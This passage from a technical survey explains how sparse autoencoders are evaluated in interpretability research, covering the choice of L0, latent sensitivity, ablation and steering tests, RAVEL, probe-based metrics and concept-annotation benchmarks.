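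This is direct evidence against ranking sparse autoencoders by the sparsity-fidelity curve, but only where L0 is below the true value. Activations in the toy models are also sums of fixed directions by construction, which is still a hypothesis for language models.

### Too many active latents

An L0 that is too high also produces wrong latents, but for a different reason. When an SAE can use more latents than there are active features, many dictionaries reconstruct the input almost perfectly, so minimizing reconstruction error does little to favor the correct one. In the 50-feature model, an SAE with an L0 of 18 learned some mixed latents but also many correct ones. Setting L0 too high was less damaging in that experiment than setting it too low, since an L0 of 5 produced no correct latents.

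An L0 that is too high is also easier to correct than one that is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs, one starting at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2, moved both gradually to 11 over 25,000 training steps, and kept them there for 5,000 more. The first learned the correct features, but the second still had many incorrect latents at the end. Their explanation is that training at a low L0 favors mixed latents, which further training can't easily undo, whereas no comparable pressure keeps faulty latents in place when L0 is high.

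### Choosing L0 from the decoder

Mixed latents share components of the same features, so their directions are more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to look for a good L0 without labels. For an SAE with h latents, they calculate

c_dec = the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all h(h − 1)/2 pairs of latents

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the latents' directions. In the two-feature example, c_dec is 0 for the true dictionary and about 0.71 for the mixed one. The method is to train SAEs at a range of L0 values and look for the lowest c_dec. In the 50-feature toy model, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It remained close to the true value when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forces them to overlap as they would in superposition.

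Latents can be wrong even when c_dec is low. For example, the directions (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2 are perpendicular, so they give a c_dec of 0, although both mix f₁ and f₂. c_dec is more informative for comparing SAEs that differ only in L0.

For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked c_dec against sparse probing, in which a simple classifier recognises a labelled concept from only a few latents. In both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the L0 values with a low c_dec broadly matched those with the best probing scores. This matters because c_dec is computed without the labels that sparse probing needs. The agreement was imperfect, especially at high L0, and at layer 5 c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range of L0.

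The published 2026 version of *Sparse but Wrong* makes a more cautious recommendation than an earlier version. The earlier version covered only BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and its measure was based on how strongly the latents' directions project onto the training activations. It put the correct L0 at about 200 to 250 and noted that most published SAEs with a recorded L0 were below 100. The 2026 version adds JumpReLU SAEs, more layers and a Llama model, and replaces the projection measure with c_dec. It recommends c_dec mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low, and advises using it alongside tests such as sparse probing where labels exist. It still concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

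Choosing L0 this way takes a lot of compute because it requires training many SAEs. The earlier version describes a procedure that adjusts L0 during training, starting high and lowering it slowly. The procedure worked well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real ones, where the measure is noisy, takes many steps to respond to a change in L0, and is nearly flat just above the best L0.

### Whether there is one correct L0

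In the toy models, a correct L0 exists by construction if the SAE has one latent for each feature, but the best L0 changes with the SAE's width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature model and reasoned that these should learn the 25 most frequent features, which have a combined L0 of 7.6. The latents were cleanest near 7.6, not 11, although they still mixed in some of the features that had no latent. The best L0 therefore depends on both the data and the SAE, and the latents can be wrong even at that value.

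An average also leaves out how the number of active features varies between tokens. In the two-feature example, the average is 0.2 + 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, so a limit of one latent per token is above the average but too low for the 30 percent of tokens that contain both features. The theorem assumes an average above one, so it doesn't cover this example, but mixed latents still give a lower error than the true ones under this limit. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 0.9 could use two latents on the tokens with both features and none on the empty ones, and the true dictionary would have no error. A TopK SAE would need k = 2 to achieve this. The best setting therefore depends on the architecture, even when the data are identical.

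Results on real models don't agree on the best L0 either. *A is for Absorption* found the cleanest first-letter latents in SAEs with an L0 of at most about 100, while the earlier version of *Sparse but Wrong* recommended at least 200 for one layer of a Gemma 2 model. These studies used different SAEs and tests, so neither refutes the other. First letters are a single, very regular type of concept, and the probing tasks cover other types, so the best L0 may well depend on what the latents are meant to detect.

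The evidence supports a narrower claim, that for a given model layer, dataset and SAE design, latents get worse when L0 falls too far below the number of features the SAE needs to represent at once. The evidence for this lower limit is good in toy models and fairly good in the few language model layers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined. The evidence for a single best L0 above that limit is much weaker.

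### Latents that fail on similar text

Absorption is one reason a latent may miss cases of its concept. Sensitivity, the probability that a latent fires on text similar to the text that normally activates it, measures such misses whatever their cause. Reading a latent's strongest examples cannot reveal low sensitivity, because the latent fired on all of them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 activating passages for each latent and had a language model write ten similar ones. A latent's score is the share of new passages on which it fires. Because the method depends on the new passages being similar, human raters judged 62 that did not activate the latent, alongside controls. They rated 79 percent of the 62 indistinguishable from the original examples and only one unrelated. Among new passages that did activate the latent, they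 rated 83 percent indistinguishable.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Most interpretable latents were therefore also sensitive, but a clear description did not guarantee sensitivity.

Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 were slightly more sensitive. The same general trend appeared, with more noise, across seven architectures from SAEBench. Like the low-L0 results in *Sparse but Wrong*, this suggests that latents can be less dependable when fewer are active. However, the study excludes latents with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, as well as latents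 that fail to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These rules removed 79 percent of latents from the million-latent SAEs, including the rarest.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found the opposite relationship for rarer latents in TopK SAEs. They measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. Using GPT-2, they trained SAEs at every combination of three widths and three values of k, with three training runs for each. Averaged over the widths, the results for rare latents, which they define as those with a firing frequency between 0.5 and 5 percent, were:

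| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. A larger k improved reconstruction, lowering the error from 1.35 to 0.89 in the widest SAEs.

Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to the cutoff that TopK places after the k highest encoder scores. As k grows, the cutoff moves down to where many latents have almost the same score, so a slight change in wording can reorder them. The last column of the table counts inputs on which the scores just above and just below the cutoff differ by less than 0.01. In one case, a latent in 128th place, the last place above the cutoff, dropped to 155th after a paraphrase. Active latents nearest the cutoff dropped out in 94.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for those farthest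 above it.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they tested different latents and mostly different kinds of SAE. Tian and colleagues excluded many rare latents and mostly tested SAEs that don't fix the number of active latents per token. Huang and colleagues found the decline among rare latents, in SAEs whose latents compete to be active. For the paraphrase test, Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, although they had trained it on single tokens, so the drop might be different in ordinary use. Some rare latents may also track a particular word or grammatical feature, in which case they should stop firing when a paraphrase removes it.

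Huang and colleagues also changed sensitivity without changing k. They added a training term that takes the latents active on a text and keeps them ranked above their closest competitors on a paraphrase of that text. At k = 128, the sensitivity of rare latents on new texts rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888 and the share of latents that ever fire stayed near 97 percent. Sensitivity rose by only 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

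## Testing whether an SAE's latents affect the model's output

Researchers test whether a latent affects the model's output by changing the latent while the model runs and comparing the output with that of an unchanged run. They usually ablate the latent, steer with it, or swap its values between inputs.

### Ablation, steering and swapping

All three interventions add a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation vector, and they differ only in which multiple they add. Suppose an activation is (3, 1), and a latent with direction (1, 0) has a value of 2 on that input and 5 on another.

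| Intervention | Change to the activation | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | subtract 2 times the direction | (1, 1) |
| Steering with a strength of 4 | add 4 times the direction | (7, 1) |
| Swapping in the other input's value | add 5 − 2 = 3 times the direction | (6, 1) |

The later layers then run on the new activation, and the researcher records how the output changes, for example in the probability of one token.

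Ablation tests whether the model relies on a latent where the latent is active, but the output may barely change if other latents carry the same information. Steering can be applied to any input, but a high strength can push the activation to values that never occur naturally. Swapping uses only values that real inputs produced, although their combination with the rest of the activation may still be new.

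The calculation above leaves in place the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct (the reconstruction error). *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the SAE's reconstruction in both runs, once with the latent and once without it. Either method isolates the latent's effect. Comparing the ablated reconstruction with the original activation would not, because the difference would also include the whole reconstruction error.

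### Changing one fact with RAVEL

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) uses swapping to test whether latents can change one attribute of an entity and leave the others intact. In an example that Karvonen and colleagues give for the SAEBench version, the aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language of Paris. The test has three steps:

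1. The SAE encodes the token "Paris" from prompts about the city's country and language, and the token "Tokyo" from another prompt.
2. A training procedure learns a binary mask, which determines the latents that take their values from Tokyo. The others keep their values from Paris.
3. The decoder turns the mixed code into an activation, which replaces the original one at "Paris", and the model completes the prompts.

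The cause score measures how well the intervention changes the intended attribute, here the country from France to Japan. The isolation score measures how well it preserves the other attributes. The final score is the average of the two, because each is easy to maximise alone. A mask that transfers nothing leaves every attribute intact, so it gets a perfect isolation score but a cause score of zero. If the SAE reconstructs well, a mask that transfers everything roughly turns Paris into Tokyo, which changes the country but also the language. Both masks get a final score of about 0.5, so only a score well above that suggests that the SAE stores the attributes in separate latents.

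The procedure learns the mask, so RAVEL tests a set of latents, and the set can be large. When Hoang and colleagues applied SAEBench's procedure to the country attribute on Gemma 2 2B, it selected 12,900 of about 65,000 latents in a ReLU SAE and 2,828 in a TopK SAE of the same width. A good RAVEL score therefore doesn't imply that any one latent means "is in Japan".

### Ablations that a probe scores

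Two other SAEBench metrics use ablation. Karvonen and colleagues chose ablation over steering because it removes a concept completely only if it covers every latent that represents the concept. Steering a few important latents can change a model's behaviour even if many others also represent the concept.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a linear probe trained on data that contains a spurious correlation. If every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man, a probe trained to recognise profession will partly rely on gender. The evaluator finds the latents most relevant to gender, sets them to zero, and tests the probe on the SAE's altered output. If the probe's accuracy on professions rises, say from 65 to 85 percent on data without the correlation, those latents held much of the information about gender and little about profession.

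Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. The evaluator trains one probe for each class, ablates the latents most relevant to one class, and measures the accuracy of all the probes. If the accuracy of that class's probe falls from 95 to 60 percent and the others stay near 95, the class has latents of its own. If accuracy falls for all the probes, the classes share latents. Karvonen and colleagues compute both metrics with between 5 and 500 ablated latents and focus on 20, which is few enough for a person to inspect.

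SCR and TPP measure changes in a probe, not in the model's output. Karvonen and colleagues compute them from stored activations without running the model, which makes them cheap. The ablation is a real intervention, but its effect ends at a classifier that the evaluator trained, and the model's later layers may not use the information that the classifier uses. High scores show that the SAE keeps concepts in separate latents, which is useful to know, but only RAVEL among these three tests whether the model behaves differently. (Scores on all three also vary with L0.)

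### Why activity does not settle effect

Researchers often look for the latents behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether such evidence can predict the effect of an intervention. In one example, an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but changing that coordinate alone has no effect on the output.

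They define the effect of an intervention to first order, which means that they treat the output as a straight line near the current activation. Let H be the activations, F(H) the output of interest (here the log-probability of the correct answer), and Δ(H) the change that the intervention makes. The first-order effect is

α = the average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

where ∇F(H) is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes along each coordinate. One backward pass through the model per prompt is enough to compute it. For a single coordinate with F(x) = x² and x = 2, the gradient is 4. Reducing x by 0.1 should then change the output by −0.4, and the true change is −0.39. Ablating x completely should change it by −8, but the true change is only −4, so the approximation is good for small changes and can fail for large ones.

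Guo and colleagues first prove that observations of activations and outputs generally cannot determine α. Suppose a researcher has observed the activations and outputs for two prompts, and v is a direction perpendicular to the difference between the activations. Adding any multiple of the movement along v to the output function doesn't change the output on either prompt, but it does change the effect of steering along v. The observations are therefore compatible with any effect, positive or negative. This result holds when the average edit moves outside the space spanned by the observed activations and nothing else restricts the output function. In their experiments, which compare at most eleven prompts at a time, almost all of the steering edit lay outside that space. Someone with access to the model can avoid the problem by computing the gradient.

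Their main theorem relates α to ρ, the change that a linear probe predicts for the same intervention:

ρ − α = s + c − e

The Stein residual s arises because the output can curve, so a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the model's average local slope. The omitted-variable term c arises when other parts of the activation vary with what the probe reads but the intervention does not change them. In the example with two equal coordinates, c accounts for the whole gap.

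The last term, e, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. Suppose a latent is 2 on half of the prompts, where the gradient along its direction is 3, and 0 on the other half, where the gradient is −3. Ablation only changes the prompts on which the latent is active, so its average first-order effect is ½ × (−2 × 3) = −3, even though the average gradient is zero. Steering with a fixed strength makes the same edit on every prompt, so e is zero.

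The theorem is an identity and doesn't predict how large the gap will be. Guo and colleagues measured the gap on SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven tasks such as recalling capitals and simple addition. For latents selected by FDFI, a feature-importance method, the first-order effect of steering was typically 2.8 to 4.6 percent as large as the probe's coefficient. When they steered by small amounts, the median ratio of the real effect to the first-order effect was 1.00 for every model.

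For ablations of single latents, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 percent. The probe does worse than guessing partly because it uses only the last token. It predicts zero change for a latent that fires only on earlier tokens, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe almost entirely missed the first-order effect of about a third of the selected latents, and nearly all of these never fired on the last token.

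The difference also matters when choosing which latents to use. In 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, the latent with the largest first-order effect also had the largest real steering effect. FDFI's top latent had the largest steering effect in 3 combinations, and the probe's top latent in 1. As an illustration, Guo and colleagues afterwards chose the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating FDFI's top latent barely changed this probability, while ablating its 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though the second ablation removed a vector only a quarter as long.

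The gradient can't replace direct tests of strong interventions. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a latent's maximum activation, the actual effect differed from the first-order estimate by more than half for most latents. Their measure also covers only the correct answer's log-probability, so a latent with a large effect on it could still disrupt other outputs.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

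A latent's direction, like its activity, does not guarantee that it affects the model's output. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy model that represents 32 known features in 8 dimensions, 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar direction, ignoring sign. A match usually counted as successful if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

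Bal then presented each feature alone, ablated its matched latent, and calculated the ablation specificity, which is the drop in the feature's output divided by the average change in the other features' outputs. If the feature's output drops by 0.5 and the others change by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. The audit compared a good SAE with one that Bal had deliberately degraded by allowing too many active latents. The first two rows are averages over three training runs.

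| | k = 4 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.0106 | 0.0003 |
| Features with a successful match | 100% | 11% |
| Median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 0 |
| Matched latents that never fired for their feature | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |

Across both SAEs, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.657 with the logarithm of specificity. A better geometric match therefore usually meant a better causal one, but the 17 latents in the degraded SAE were important exceptions. They were inert, meaning they stayed at zero on all 500 samples of their feature, so ablating them changed nothing. A latent's decoder direction can therefore match a feature even if the latent never fires on it.

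In this audit, the sparser SAE was better both geometrically and causally, even though its reconstruction error was higher. Choosing by L0 would therefore have worked better than choosing by reconstruction error. The result distinguishes geometric match from causal match, but it does not show that L0 is uninformative. It also fits the toy results on setting L0 too high, since Bal's inputs contain an average of only 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 active features.

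Bal's abstract overstates the finding by saying that 77 percent of successfully matched features were inert. That figure is 17 of all 22 pairs, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as reaching a cosine of 0.90. When Bal retrained both SAEs with a fully reproducible procedure, the degraded SAE still did worse, but by much less than in the first audit. The median specificities were 133.8 for the good SAE and 68.3 for the degraded one, and 2 of 22 successfully matched latents were inert in the good SAE, compared with 3 of 18 in the degraded one.

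The second audit also showed why five latents were inert. All of them belonged to pairs of features that the toy model represents as opposite directions on one axis. The SAE had learned one latent for the axis, and because latents cannot be negative, it fired for only one of the two features. In the good SAE, for example, one latent fired on every sample of feature 1, with a specificity of 535, and on none of feature 8, although its absolute cosine with feature 8 was 0.9997. Steering the same latent in the negative direction raised feature 8, with a specificity of 310. Ablating a latent can therefore have no effect on a feature even when steering that latent changes it.

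Bal ran a small test on a real model, GPT-2 small. Of 83 concepts, 7 had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the concept's direction. Bal used this lower standard because the concept directions were only estimates. One of those latents never fired for its concept.

### Effects that change with the context

Ablating a latent always moves the activation along the same line, but later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the output in different contexts. To measure how much these changes vary, Hoang and colleagues ablated each latent in many contexts on Gemma 2 2B and recorded the change in the model's logits, the scores it gives all possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. One of their measures is the average cosine similarity between the changes from each pair of contexts. It is 1 if ablation always changes the logits in the same direction. If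 the changes in two contexts have the same direction and the change in a third is exactly opposite, the average is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 ≈ −0.33.

The experiment compared value-like latents with pointer-like latents. The value-like latents came from RAVEL's country attribute, which depends on facts the model learned in training. The pointer-like latents came from tasks whose answer depends on the prompt, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a random word sequence and copying the word that followed it. Few latents of either kind had one consistent effect. The effects of value-like latents more often stayed within a few directions, while those of pointer-like latents mostly had no simple structure. This makes sense for copying, because a latent that helps copy a word should affect a different token each time.

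A scattered effect can still be important. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of trigger words, and the model must give the label for the set that appears in a new list. Hoang and colleagues ablated all the latents they had selected for this task at once, using only examples that the model normally answers correctly. They repeated this with random sets of latents of the same size and similar activity.

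| SAE | Latents ablated | Accuracy | Accuracy with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka with BatchTopK | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |

In all three SAEs, the selected latents mattered more than the random ones, both on this task and on the three others. The difference was smallest for copying with the ReLU SAE, where accuracy fell to 95.7 percent for the selected latents and 98.3 percent for random sets. These tests show that a set of latents matters as a whole, but they don't show that each latent in it is necessary. They also suggest that a steering test with one fixed target token would underestimate latents whose correct effect depends on the prompt.

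### The same kind of latent in different SAEs

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied single-token latents, whose intended effect is unusually clear. Each responds to one vocabulary item, so ablating it should lower that token's logit. The researchers selected latents whose directions closely matched one token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. They ablated these latents wherever they were active in 4,096 passages of web text and, for comparison, ablated other latents of similar strength from the same SAE.

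The tests covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE family. In 178 of those layers, ablating single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the comparison latents. The average effect was often small. Content nouns accounted for 52 percent of the single-token latents, and ablating one of these latents changed its token's logit by −0.063 on average, which reduces the token's odds by about 6 percent. The average change for numbers and digits was −0.522.

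The effect of ablation depended heavily on depth. With the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. Ablations in early layers caused more disruption in the layers that followed. Comparing two SAEs from different depths would therefore mostly measure the effect of depth.

Cho and colleagues also report large differences between SAE families. After each ablation, they decoded the activation at the same layer as if it were the model's final one, and checked whether the token's rank stayed within twice its original value. It did for 96 to 98 percent of latents from Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, and for 62 to 71 percent from Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues conclude that other latents make up for the loss in Llama Scope. However, the two families differ in base model,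 training data, width and training method, and Gemma Scope reached 91 percent on the smaller Gemma 3 1B. A small enough edit would also leave the rank unchanged even if nothing made up for it.

Comparisons on a single base model are more informative. On two Gemma models, Cho and colleagues found that BatchTopK latents had larger effects than Gemma Scope latents for the same tokens. In a more controlled test at one layer, with SAEs of equal width, JumpReLU latents had larger effects than TopK latents (p = 0.036). Because Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, the activation function alone probably doesn't explain the first result. A latent's effect in one SAE is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a similar latent in another.

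### Matching the strength of interventions

Two SAEs can appear to differ in causal quality only because one intervention is larger than the other. A difference in L0 can cause this. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the same activation, of length 10, as a sum of perpendicular vectors of equal length, one from each active latent. The first SAE has 4 active latents, which each contribute a vector of length 5, and the second has 25, which each contribute a vector of length 2. Ablating one latent in the first SAE removes a vector 2.5 times as long, which could have a larger effect on the model's output even if the first SAE's latents are no better.

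An evaluator can correct for this by scaling the interventions to the same strength, but the result depends on how strength is defined. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two definitions. They took pairs of sentences in which the next word should be "is" in one and "are" in the other, and swapped the values of 12 latents between the two sentences. They did this once with the values from the SAE's encoder and once with values they had refitted to reconstruct the activation at least as well, keeping the latents' directions the same.

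On 304 new inputs for Llama 3.1 8B, the swap with the encoder's values made the model prefer the other sentence's answer 175 times. When Zhang and colleagues scaled the refitted swap to the same total length, it failed to change the model's preference on 11 of those 175 inputs and changed it on one other input. When they instead scaled it to change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, measured by KL divergence, the model preferred the same answer under both swaps on every input. The average difference between the two swaps' effects fell from 0.181 to 0.021 logits.

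KL divergence isn't always the right measure to match. On 24 inputs about gender agreement with Gemma 2 2B, matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement, with an average difference of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL divergence and 0.085 for total length. Matching by KL divergence also uses the model's output on the input being tested, including the two answer tokens, so some of the agreement results from the matching itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat this matching as a way to diagnose disagreement and don't assume that the encoder's values are correct.

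The experiment used one set of latents at a time, but the problem should be at least as serious when comparing separately trained SAEs, because their directions also differ. Matching interventions by length shows which SAE affects the output more for a change of the same size in the activation. Matching them by KL divergence holds the total change in the output fixed and shows how much of it goes to the intended tokens.

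In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) uses ablation, which removes exactly what the latent contributed, so Li does not have to choose a strength. Li trained SAEs from different random seeds on the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP and matched their latents by direction. A pair passed if the squared difference between the first latent's ablation effect and the second's was at most 25 percent of the first effect's squared size. The size of the contribution still matters, because a second effect in the same direction as the first but half its size only just passes.

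Li also gives a formula for the corresponding error at the layer where the ablation takes place:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity between the two latents' directions, ρ is the cosine similarity between their activity across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. If r = 1 and c = ρ = 0.9, the error is 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, which is above the limit of 0.25.

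In three combinations of model, layer and SAE width, 12, 41 and 70 percent of pairs passed. None passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose directions were random. In the combination where 12 percent passed, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though both their decoder directions and their encoder directions had a cosine above 0.7. The formula predicted most outcomes without running the later layers, but not all. One pair had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer but 0.451 at the model's output, and the disagreement persisted on a new set of images.

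## Testing whether an SAE's latents match known concepts

Interventions show whether a latent affects the model's output, but not what it represents. To test that, researchers compare the latent's activity with an independent reference, such as a label, a position in an image or a feature planted in synthetic data.

### Precision and recall for one latent

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 photographs of birds, and 50 of the photographs show a striped wing. A latent fires on 40 photographs, and 30 of those show a striped wing. Its precision is therefore 30/40 = 0.75, and its recall is 30/50 = 0.60, because it misses 20 of the striped wings. F1 combines the two:

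F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

Accuracy would be a poor substitute for F1 because a latent that never fires would be correct on 950 of the 1,000 photographs, nearly as many as this latent's 970.

Absorption lowers recall, because the latent misses some cases of its concept. A latent that mixes two concepts tends to have low precision. Both measures treat a latent as either on or off, so they depend on the activation level chosen as the cut-off. The Arabic-script latent in *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, was more precise where it was strongly active.

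### Sparse probing

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents together contain enough information to recognise a concept. *DB-KSVD* (2025), which proposes a different way to learn the directions, follows the procedure of Karvonen and colleagues and applies it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes:

1. For one class, calculate how much higher each latent's average activation is on images of that class than on all other images.
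2. Keep the k latents with the largest difference.
3. Train a logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier, on the values of those k latents.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy, repeat the procedure for every class, and average the results.

With k = 1, a high score requires a single latent that separates the class from everything else. A larger k allows for concepts that the SAE splits across several latents. The classifier also learns an activation threshold, so a latent that fires weakly on many wrong images and strongly on the right ones can score well despite its low precision.

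Sparse probing is a rather lenient test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a fully trained BatchTopK SAE with one whose decoder stayed frozen during training. Both had an L0 of 160 and were trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.430 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.669 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.768 |
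| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.562 |

Training the decoder almost doubled the explained variance but raised the one-latent probing score by only about 0.05, probably because sparse probing uses the latents' activations and ignores their decoder directions. The encoder can learn to detect useful patterns even if those directions are poor, so a good probing score is weak evidence that the directions are right. The score may also be too insensitive to compare similar SAEs, since Chanin found that it carries little signal about differences between variants of one design.

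### Automated interpretability

Automated interpretability needs no labelled concepts. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "legal terms". A language model then receives other passages without their activations and uses the description to predict which of them activate the latent. If four of ten passages activate it, and the model picks three of those and one other, it classifies eight of the ten correctly.

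The reference here is weaker than a label because the description comes from the latent's own examples. The test therefore shows that a latent is easy to describe, but not that it covers a concept chosen in advance. For example, a model might describe an animal latent that never fires on dogs as "animals", and the mistake would lower the score only if the test passages included dogs. Consistent with this, Tian and colleagues found that some latents with high interpretability scores often fail to fire on text similar to their examples.

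### Birds with annotated attributes

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, fixed the concepts in advance. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs that people labelled with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of CLIP, a vision model that learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2. Their TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs used 32 active latents per image, about the average number of attributes in a CUB photograph. They also trained JumpReLU SAEs, whose L0 is not fixed.

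For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues found the single latent with the highest F1. Because an SAE may split an attribute among several latents, they also built small groups of latents. To build a group, they picked the latent that best matched the attribute, set aside the images on which it fired, and picked the latent that best matched the remaining images. They repeated this until adding another latent no longer improved the group's F1, counting the group as active if any of its latents fired.

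Suppose ten images show a striped belly. One latent fires on six of them and on nothing else, for an F1 of 0.75. A second latent fires on the other four and on one image without a striped belly. Together they have a precision of 10/11 and a recall of 1, so the group's F1 is 0.95. Klotz and colleagues recommend a selection rule that favours precision over recall, since other latents in the group can cover the cases that one misses. Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the attributes better than single latents did, but still much less well than classifiers trained directly on CLIP's output.

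A wide SAE has an advantage in this test because a few of its thousands of latents will match an attribute by chance. Even an untrained SAE matched more attributes as its width increased. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same width.

A latent can also match a label because it tracks something that usually accompanies the concept. In one SAE, the four top images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one contained no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, one attribute of a bird changes, such as from a plain breast to a spotted one. In 2,534 others, an object disappears from a scene. Their TAPAScore is the change in how often the latents for the added attribute fire, minus the change in how often the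 latents for the removed attribute fire. If the "spotted" latents go from firing on 20 percent of the images to 70 percent, and the "plain" latents go from 80 to 40 percent, the score is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9.

Klotz and colleagues describe this as a causal test, and it does test how changing the image affects the latent. They don't change the latent itself, so the score measures grounding and is not evidence that the vision model uses the latent.

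SAEs that matched the labels better did not always respond better to the edits. In TopK SAEs for CLIP on the bird photographs, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked at a small width and then fell sharply. On COCO, TAPAScore fell in the widest TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs even though their match with the labels did not. The declines were mostly milder with DINOv2. Across all the CLIP SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated on the bird photographs. On COCO, the correlation was near zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. The TopK SAEs had the same L0 at every width, so L0 could not have revealed how their scores changed with width.

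Some of the edited images are flawed. When the researchers reviewed a sample of bird pairs that had passed an automatic check, they rejected 10.7 percent. Latents for attributes that an edit was supposed to leave unchanged also switched on or off in 21 percent of cases for birds and 12 percent for COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but 21 percent is not negligible. Unintended changes to the images may explain some of it. Labelling errors can also affect the results. Some latents for striped breasts were marked wrong for firing on a striped bird that the annotators had mislabelled, whereas the latents for "orange upperparts" made a real mistake by firing on birds with orange underparts.

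### Matching a location

A label for a whole image doesn't show which part of the image activates a latent. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, measure this with spatial localization accuracy. They use SAEs that were already available for language models, whose latents have text descriptions, and train a linear layer that converts image patches into activations that these SAEs can reconstruct. The measurement has three steps:

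1. For each image, find the three latents with the highest activations and the patch where each one peaks.
2. Use a language model to discard latents whose descriptions don't name an object in the image.
3. Calculate how often the patch for each remaining latent lies inside the box that people drew around the object.

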